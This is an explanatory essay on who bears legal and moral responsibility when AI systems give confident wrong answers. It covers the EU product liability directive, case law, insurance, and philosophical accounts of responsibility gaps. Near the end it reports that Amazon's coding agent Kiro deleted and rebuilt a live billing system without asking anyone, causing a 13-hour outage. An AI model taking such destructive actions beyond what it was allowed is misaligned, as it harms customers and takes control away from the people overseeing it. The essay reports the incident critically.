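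The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. A correction in May 2026 fixed the original text, which said "after 9 December" and so left products launched on that day under neither directive. A chatbot launched in 2025 could still come under the new rules if an update or continued learning substantially modifies it, because that counts as a new release. Where no more specific safety rules apply, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way.

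### Who has to pay the injured person

Suppose a hospital uses an AI dosing assistant that a software firm built on another company's language model. A patient needs 5 milligrams of a drug. The assistant writes "Give 50 milligrams", with no sign of doubt, and a nurse follows the instruction. The patient suffers liver damage.

The patient can claim against the software firm as the manufacturer, and also against the model's provider if the model was a defective component. Either may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU instead. The hospital counts as a manufacturer only if it developed the assistant, put its own name on it or substantially modified it. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* points out that training an AI system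 on one's own data could be such a modification.

Under the directive, a third party's mistake, such as the nurse's failure to notice that the dose was ten times too high, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The injured person's own fault can reduce it, so a patient who asked a chatbot for a dose and ignored the leaflet in the box might receive less.

Warnings also give manufacturers less protection than they gave the defendants in the Hangzhou and Walters cases. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Contract terms cannot exclude or limit liability to the injured person.

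### An overdose, a refund and an accusation

The directive provides compensation only for death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Of three confident errors that could do similar amounts of harm, only one is clearly covered.

| Confident error | Harm | Does the directive cover it? | Other possible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
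| "Give 50 milligrams" instead of 5 | Liver damage | Yes, as personal injury | Negligence, against the hospital |
| "You can return assembled furniture within 60 days" | The price of a sofa | No, the loss is purely financial | Contract or misrepresentation, against the shop |
| "He embezzled money from his employer" | Lost reputation and customers | No | Defamation |

If the patient loses €20,000 in earnings by missing work, the manufacturer must compensate for that loss because it results from an injury. The falsely accused man could not recover the same amount in lost business under the directive. He might have a claim if the accusation caused depression that doctors recognised as damage to his health, since personal injury includes psychological harm of that kind. He would also have to show that the defect caused the illness.

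ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

The usual argument for excluding financial losses is that they have no natural limit. One wrong tax deadline could mislead 100,000 taxpayers, while a broken kettle can scald only the people near it. The exclusion matters a great deal for language models because the main cases so far (Moffatt, the Munich publishers, the Hangzhou user and Walters) all concerned money or reputation, so the directive would have covered none of them. The publishers' claim would also have failed because the directive compensates only natural persons.

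### When the manufacturer can't explain the error

A patient who blames an AI system for an injury usually knows much less about it than the company that made it. Under Article 9 of the directive, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. The manufacturer may also have to compile existing information into a new document and present it in a form the patient can understand.

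Article 10 then lets the court presume part of her case in several situations.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
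| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A confident error is rarely that obvious, because an incorrect "50 milligrams" reads as smoothly as a correct "5 milligrams". The rule on breached safety requirements could apply to a product without the legally required logging, but the AI Act's logging duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028.

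The last row matters most for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a reason proof may be excessively difficult. Under the recitals, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that difficulty. The claimant must still show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

For example, the patient's expert could run the saved question through the assistant 20 times and get the tenfold dose in 12 of the replies. That would be good evidence of a defect, even if nobody had found its cause. If the court presumed a defect, the software firm could rebut the presumption with a log showing that the nurse had entered the wrong drug, but not by saying that it didn't know why the model wrote 50. In many other lawsuits the claimant has to prove what went wrong, so the maker benefits when nobody can explain the system. Here the maker bears much of the risk that the error can't be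 explained, and good records would help it more than an attribution graph.

The presumptions don't make every wrong answer a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, but the directive doesn't set an acceptable number of wrong doses per 10,000. That a better product exists doesn't by itself prove a defect. A court could ask whether a simple check against the drug's maximum dose would have caught the error. It could also consider how the assistant presented its answers, since presentation is a factor under Article 7. An assistant that displays "98 percent" beside doses that are right 90 percent of the time arguably leads hospitals to expect more safety than it delivers.

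### What the manufacturer can say in its defence

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence does not work if the defect comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If a new version of the language model introduced the dosing error, the software firm can't avoid liability by arguing that the original version was safe.

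The model's provider has its own defence if it can show that the defect in the finished assistant was due to the assistant's design or to instructions from the software firm. For example, it would not be liable if the software firm's program had moved a decimal point after the model wrote "5".

The most contested defence, "development risk", frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Developers have known for years that language models invent facts, so that tendency would be hard to call undiscoverable. A manufacturer might reply that it could not have found this particular error among millions of possible questions. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) supports part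 of that reply, describing the test as specific to the product and defect in question. But the recitals say that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

### Can a false answer be a defect?

According to the recitals, information is not a product, so the directive does not apply to the content of media files or e-books. A manufacturer could also contest the patient's claim by arguing that "Give 50 milligrams" is just incorrect information.

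The leading case on this question arose from a health column in the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung*. On 31 December 2016 the column advised readers with rheumatism to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours. The columnist, a member of a religious order and an expert in herbal medicine, had meant two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

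In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It treated the advice as a service and the printed paper as only its medium. The advice could not make the paper defective because it was unrelated to the paper's inherent characteristics, such as its presentation or use. The reader could still try other claims, such as one based on fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the result but not with all of the court's arguments.

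The ruling applied the 1985 directive, and it can be read either way for AI. A chatbot that recommends applying horseradish for two to five hours gives the same bad advice as the newspaper, and it would be odd if the reader's rights depended on who wrote the sentence. But an AI system, unlike a printing press, produces the advice, and its design affects how often that advice is wrong. The recitals also treat a continuous supply of traffic data as a component of a navigation system, so information can be part of a product if the product needs it to work.

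The likely result depends on what the software is for. If it sets an infusion pump to 50 milligrams by itself, the patient has a strong case, because the software causes the injury by running, without anyone having to read its output. The dosing assistant is close to this because its only purpose is to supply correct doses. A general chatbot that answers a question about horseradish looks more like the newspaper, and the Court of Justice would have to decide whether *Krone* still protects its provider.

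A US federal appeals court made a similar distinction in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. People also use a dosing assistant as a technical tool, so it resembles the charts more than the book.

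### How many countries have adopted the rules?

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition* lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and the Latvian parliament announced on 29 October that it had passed one (*Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*). So at least five of the 27 countries adopted laws before the deadline.

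Sweden's bill would apply only from 1 January 2027, according to the Swedish parliament's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted 13 countries, including France and Spain, that had not made significant progress in implementing the directive. A directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another, so a patient in a country that hasn't implemented it on time has to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

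The national versions also differ, although the directive is supposed to produce the same rules everywhere. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty in proving a defect may be enough. The law firm Jones Day reported in June 2026 that Finland's draft also left out the development-risk defence, while Germany and Sweden planned to keep it. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for an error in one country but not in another.

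Germany added a rule that lets courts order third parties to disclose evidence, which helps in cases with several suppliers. A patient who sues only the software firm could also get records from the model's provider. The provider can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal does not lead the court to presume a defect.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims outside product liability. The 2022 proposal would still have required claimants to prove fault but would have made the rest of their case easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied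 only where that link was excessively difficult to prove.

This could have helped the falsely accused man, because the proposal covered more than injuries and damaged property. It would have done less for the sofa buyer, who can already rely on what the shop told him. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving AI liability rules in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That reply is weak on compensation because the Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems but gives injured people no right to damages. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready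 for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the harder problem of how to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to one system.

Italy has meanwhile adopted its own rules. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and the right to claim directly from the responsible party's liability insurer.

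### Reform in the United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the EU's 1985 directive. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* project proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, however customers receive them. It would also let courts presume a defect and share the risk between the parties in cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties".

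The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report is due in late 2027. The government will then decide whether to legislate. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that British companies must follow the new EU rules anyway if they sell to EU consumers. Northern Ireland has to adopt those rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but had reported no significant progress by September 2026.

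### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. The best-known AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the distinction.

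Someone harmed by a false answer would have to base the claim on the product's design rather than its expression. "The chatbot told me the wrong dose" sounds like a complaint about expression, while "the company released a medical chatbot without a check on maximum doses" concerns design. Even then, product liability in most states doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Two federal bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about how the systems work and fail. Neither had passed by the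 end of 2025. Under the RISE Act, the patient with liver damage would probably have to sue the hospital or the nurse, whereas the EU directive lets her claim compensation from the manufacturer whatever the nurse did.

### What insurers will pay for

Liability insurance pays what a company owes to others, and usually its legal costs. Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. A software firm whose assistant caused an overdose might be covered under its general or professional policy, but would find out only when it made a claim. Some policies instead set a low limit for AI-related losses. A broker at Lockton told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that a policy worth $5 million might pay only $25,000 for such losses.

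In spring 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London, including Chaucer, began selling a policy specifically for AI errors. Armilla, a start-up that tests AI models, developed it. The policy covers damages and legal fees if a customer or another third party sues over an AI tool that performed badly. According to the *Financial Times*, it pays out only if the tool performed worse than the insurer expected when assessing it, so a single mistake is not enough. One example would be a tool that gave correct information 95 percent of the time at first and later only 85 percent.

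As described, the policy covers a decline in quality better than it covers confident errors. Suppose the furniture shop's bot is right 95 percent of the time when the policy starts, and its accuracy is the same when it invents the refund rule. Its quality hasn't declined, and the invented rule is among the 5 percent of answers the insurer already expected to be wrong.

A policyholder also needs records to prove that the bot's accuracy has declined. Suppose the shop checks 20 of the bot's answers and finds three errors. A bot that was still right 95 percent of the time would make at least three errors in 7.5 percent of such samples, so the insurer could reasonably blame chance. If the shop checks 100 answers and finds 15 errors, chance is a very poor explanation, because the same bot would make at least that many errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such samples.

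Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies with such exclusions. Berkley's exclusion would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could affect almost any company with a chatbot on its website. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers adopt, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) urged insurance brokers to check existing policies for gaps before the new product liability act took effect.

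Insurers worry more about thousands of simultaneous claims than about one large claim. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of an AI error that costs €100,000. It expects to pay €1 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will pay more than €2 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same language model and the errors occur only when a faulty update affects them all, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €100 million in the other. The average is the same, but a small insurer could go bankrupt in the bad year.

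An exclusion doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The patient could win her case against the software firm and still receive little if the firm has neither insurance nor enough money. She could then turn to the model's provider, but only if the model itself was defective.

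## Can responsibility fall on the wrong person, or on no one?

A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury under strict liability even if nobody at the company did anything wrong, so a payment doesn't settle who deserves blame. Suppose the hospital's dosing assistant shows a score beside each dose, and a pharmacist checks only those that score below 90 percent. The assistant recommends an overdose of 50 milligrams with a score of 98 percent, so no pharmacist checks it, and the nurse gives it. The model's provider, the software firm, the hospital and the nurse all contributed, and each can blame one of the others or the score.

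### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). One is the problem of "many hands", where many people contribute to a harm. The others are the habits of treating bugs as unavoidable and of blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and the tech industry's practice of owning software without accepting liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) have since re-examined these barriers for machine learning.

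The argument about many hands starts from the idea that we blame a person for a harm only if her conduct helped cause it and she was at fault. Large groups build most software, and each member supplies a small part that may be harmless by itself, so it is hard to find anyone who clearly meets both conditions. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and managers had worked on it that the responsibility of the key individuals was hard to see.

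When several people contribute to an error, each can still be responsible for it. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose and a pharmacist fails to check it, both have failed, and neither is less to blame because of the other.

In the dosing case, all the parties relied on the same number. The model's provider never promised that its probabilities were calibrated, the software firm displayed them, the hospital chose the threshold and the nurse followed the hospital's rule. The score was wrong, but blaming the computer overlooks people's decision to use a score to choose which doses to check.

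These people also had very different chances of discovering that the score was misleading. A nurse who sees one dose at a time can't judge the score's calibration, but the software firm or the hospital could have checked it by comparing a few hundred high-scoring doses with a pharmacist's calculations. That is a reason to blame them more than the nurse.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, made a stronger claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that with some machines there is nobody to find. His argument has four premises:

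- A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
- The operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the manual explains how the machine will behave. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
- A machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
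- Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm these machines do. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this made false alarms more common. He thinks the programmer can't justly be blamed if it tells a healthy patient that she has cancer, provided everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis wouldn't solve the problem, since the program is meant for places that don't have one.

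The third premise fits most language models poorly. Their weights usually stay fixed between releases, so a developer can test the version that customers will use. Anyone who had tested the assistant could have foreseen that some patients would get a wrong dose, though not that this patient would get 50 milligrams.

Matthias considers a similar objection and replies that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that run close to their best performance, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. This is true of responsibility for choosing a particular dose, but less convincing for the decision to let high-scoring doses through unchecked, because that decision depends on statistics. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the hospital accepts about one wrong dose in fifty among those scored at 98 percent.

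Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a machine without properly warning of its dangers. A misleading score fits this exception. If doses marked "98 percent" are right only 90 percent of the time, the screen understates the risk of error by a factor of five. So even by Matthias's account, someone may be to blame for a confident error if the score was badly calibrated and the firm never tested it.

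Responsibility is harder to assign if the 98 percent was accurate, the hospital had good reasons for its threshold, and the patient was simply one of the unlucky 2 percent. There may then be nobody to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. An injured patient needs money more than a space agency does, but strict liability or a compensation fund can provide it without finding anyone at fault.

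Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four separate gaps. The first is the culpability gap, which Matthias described, where nobody deserves blame. There is a moral accountability gap if the people involved can't explain their part to those they harmed, and a public accountability gap if officials can't explain a decision to the public or its representatives. The fourth, the active responsibility gap, exists before any harm occurs, when designers and users don't know what they should do to prevent it or have little reason to do it. The division is useful because a remedy for one gap may not help with another. For example, a compensation fund would pay the patient, but it wouldn't make anyone explain the threshold or test the next version.

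Matthias has since put more emphasis on corporate power. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests he no longer sees the gap mainly as a problem of unpredictable machines.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person when no one is clearly responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

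She observes that designers, managers, software and operators share control of such a system. But when journalists and officials speak of "human error", she notes, they generally mean the operator's error, not the designers'. The blame therefore falls on the person closest to the accident, who may have had little control over it.

In her case of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, the stall warning was badly misleading. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

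American headlines focused on the pilots. The manufacturer had begun replacing the faulty type of sensor, but not yet on this plane. Elish adds that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A label saying that a chatbot can make mistakes has a similar effect. Because the provider has warned of wrong answers, the fault seems to lie with whoever believed one.

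Operators don't always take the blame, as Elish acknowledges. After the Therac-25 accidents, the blame fell on the manufacturer. The machine had indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and technicians could learn otherwise only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the cause to the software.

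A confident error falls between these cases. Like the technicians' screens, the nurse's screen gave no sign of trouble. But she could have looked up the drug's maximum dose, so it matters whether her training or the hospital's rules gave her a reason to. Elish draws on a handful of famous accidents and writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so her work doesn't establish how often operators take blame they don't deserve.

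### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

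The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that it changed its classification of her several times. Those changes were a sign of uncertainty, but Uber's design did not turn them into a timely warning. The design also ruled out emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable and relied on the driver instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact.

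According to the NTSB, the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works without help. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing. Fortune (2019) adds that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, and that its test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

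The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors had to decide for themselves whether to bring charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

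Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had real control. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber was relying for safety on a kind of attention that people are known to lose. It is fair to blame her for looking away, but harder to defend a result in which only she faced criminal charges.

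### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in a crowded, dirty cell. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face-recognition match, according to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. The software had linked his driving-licence photo to security footage of a man stealing watches from a shop in 2018.

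A face-recognition search ranks the photos in a database by their similarity to the one the police submit. Unless the software requires a minimum score, some face always comes first, even if the person in the police photo isn't in the database. Similarly, the tumour classifier assigns one of its diagnoses even to a photograph of a bicycle.

In this case the report of the match warned the police, in capital letters, that it was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. The police then showed six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video, and she picked Williams. The software had selected his photo because it resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared the same images was likely to pick him too. The line-up therefore repeated the software's error, but her choice looked like a second piece of evidence and made the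 match seem more certain.

Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city, but not the companies that made the software. The ACLU, the civil-liberties group that represented him, says on its page *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the judge by leaving facts out of his request for an arrest warrant. The lawsuit also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

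The parties settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the other main terms:

- The police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one.
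- They may not hold a line-up on the basis of a face-recognition lead alone. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- The city must audit all cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.
- The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

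The rules on line-ups directly address the false confirmation that led to Williams's arrest. The detective was not a crumple zone, because he had a written warning, the authority to investigate further and no emergency that forced him to act at once. But punishing only him would have left his colleagues with the same software and no policy. The audit and the court's supervision narrow the public accountability gap, and the training narrows the active responsibility gap. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided how to divide the blame.

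### When can a reviewer answer for an output?

The AI Act tries to prevent such errors by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendment postponed both articles.

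The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard. The duty to enable correct interpretation could be a stronger one, because a provider that displays a badly calibrated score has arguably not enabled anyone to interpret the output correctly.

For remote biometric identification, which would include a search like the one in Detroit, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this requirement disproportionate. The Williams case suggests that a second person adds little if both people compare the same two pictures.

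Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that compulsory human review often shields the company from liability, because it can blame the person who approved the output. They set three conditions for genuine oversight. The reviewer must know why the system proposes an action, what data it used and whether the action can be undone. She must have enough time to judge this information. The system must also be built so that it can't proceed if she says no.

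Even if all three conditions hold, she may still miss a confident error. The score and the reasons may support the error if both come from the model that made it, so she also needs evidence from another source, such as the patient's weight and a table of maximum doses.

The time condition is easy to test with arithmetic. A reviewer who must approve 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check only 96 and must approve the other 304 unchecked. Whoever set the quota should answer for those, unless she concealed that she wasn't checking them.

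Medsker and Virmani's example of a missing check is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a defect in a billing tool. It deleted and rebuilt the whole live system without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That may be accurate, but it leaves out that Amazon required two people to approve such changes by its human engineers and had not extended the rule to AI agents. The engineer also could not have interrupted the agent in time.

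### Is an AI system its deployer's agent?

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it (*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, cited here from the version on Bruce Schneier's website, *AI and Liability*). A company is responsible for errors by the writers it hires and is bound by contracts that its human agents sign in its name. If it could avoid liability for the same conduct by an AI system, it would have another reason to replace its staff with cheaper software. Schneier and Sanders accept that their rule would make some products unprofitable, perhaps including AI lawyers and doctors.

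The rule would work well for the furniture shop, whose customer need not care which supplier caused the error. Its fit is less clear for a general chatbot, and the Hangzhou court refused to treat the chatbot's promise as the company's own. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper under anonymous review for a 2026 conference, objects that developers, hosts and providers each control part of an AI agent, which makes it less clear who is responsible. The objection affects how those companies should share the cost more than whether the customer should be compensated.

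The comparison with employees also has a limit. A deployer can be liable for its agent without having done anything blameworthy, so the rule settles who compensates the person harmed but not who is to blame. And an employee who gives a confident wrong answer can explain herself and may lose her job, whereas a chatbot bears no consequences, so the deployer has to supply all of the caution.

### Vendor contracts and buyers who trusted the vendor

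Contracts between companies often leave most of the risk with the customer. Suppose the software firm that makes the dosing assistant bought access to the language model on common terms.

| Contract term | Effect after the overdose |
|---|---|
| The vendor supplies the model "as is" and doesn't promise accurate output | The firm can't easily argue that the wrong dose breached the contract |
| The customer must review output before using it | The vendor can point to the missing check |
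| The vendor's liability is limited to the past year's fees | The firm recovers only a small part of what it paid the patient |
| The vendor covers copyright claims over the output | This doesn't help, because the claim is about an injury |

If the firm paid €24,000 in fees over the past year and owes the patient €300,000, a valid cap leaves it with at least €276,000 of the cost. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe similarly required users to evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, and capped the company's liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was higher. Several vendors have agreed to bear the copyright risk for business customers, so they could in principle accept some of the risk of wrong answers too.

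A clause that requires the customer to review the system's output is reasonable if the customer can do so. But customers often buy these systems to avoid checking everything by hand, and the checks they still do are most likely to miss confident errors. The clause can then make customers responsible for the errors they are least likely to catch.

Christian Debes of SPRYFOX is stricter with buyers. He told Help Net Security that "I trusted the vendor" has never been a great defence. He thinks a company that buys a system for consequential decisions must be able to explain, at least roughly, how it works, what data it was trained on and what its known limitations are. He considers it a failure of governance if the company can't. He has some sympathy for executives, who often lack the expertise to evaluate such systems. He regards a vendor who can't explain its product in plain language as a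 warning sign.

Debes is right that buyers can't hand over all responsibility, but the explanation he asks for would not reveal a misleading score. A hospital could understand roughly how the assistant works and still not know whether doses scored 98 percent are right 98 percent of the time. It would do better to check 100 of those doses against a pharmacist's calculations before relying on the score. If the score is accurate, about two will be wrong, with less than a 2 percent chance of six or more. If the doses are right only 90 percent of the time, about ten will be wrong.

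A hospital that could easily have run this test but didn't shares the blame for the overdose, even if the vendor's brochure was misleading. If the hospital did run the test and the vendor later changed the model without notice, most of the blame shifts to the vendor. The tax adviser has neither the staff nor the data for such a test, but she can look up the one date she is about to send her client.
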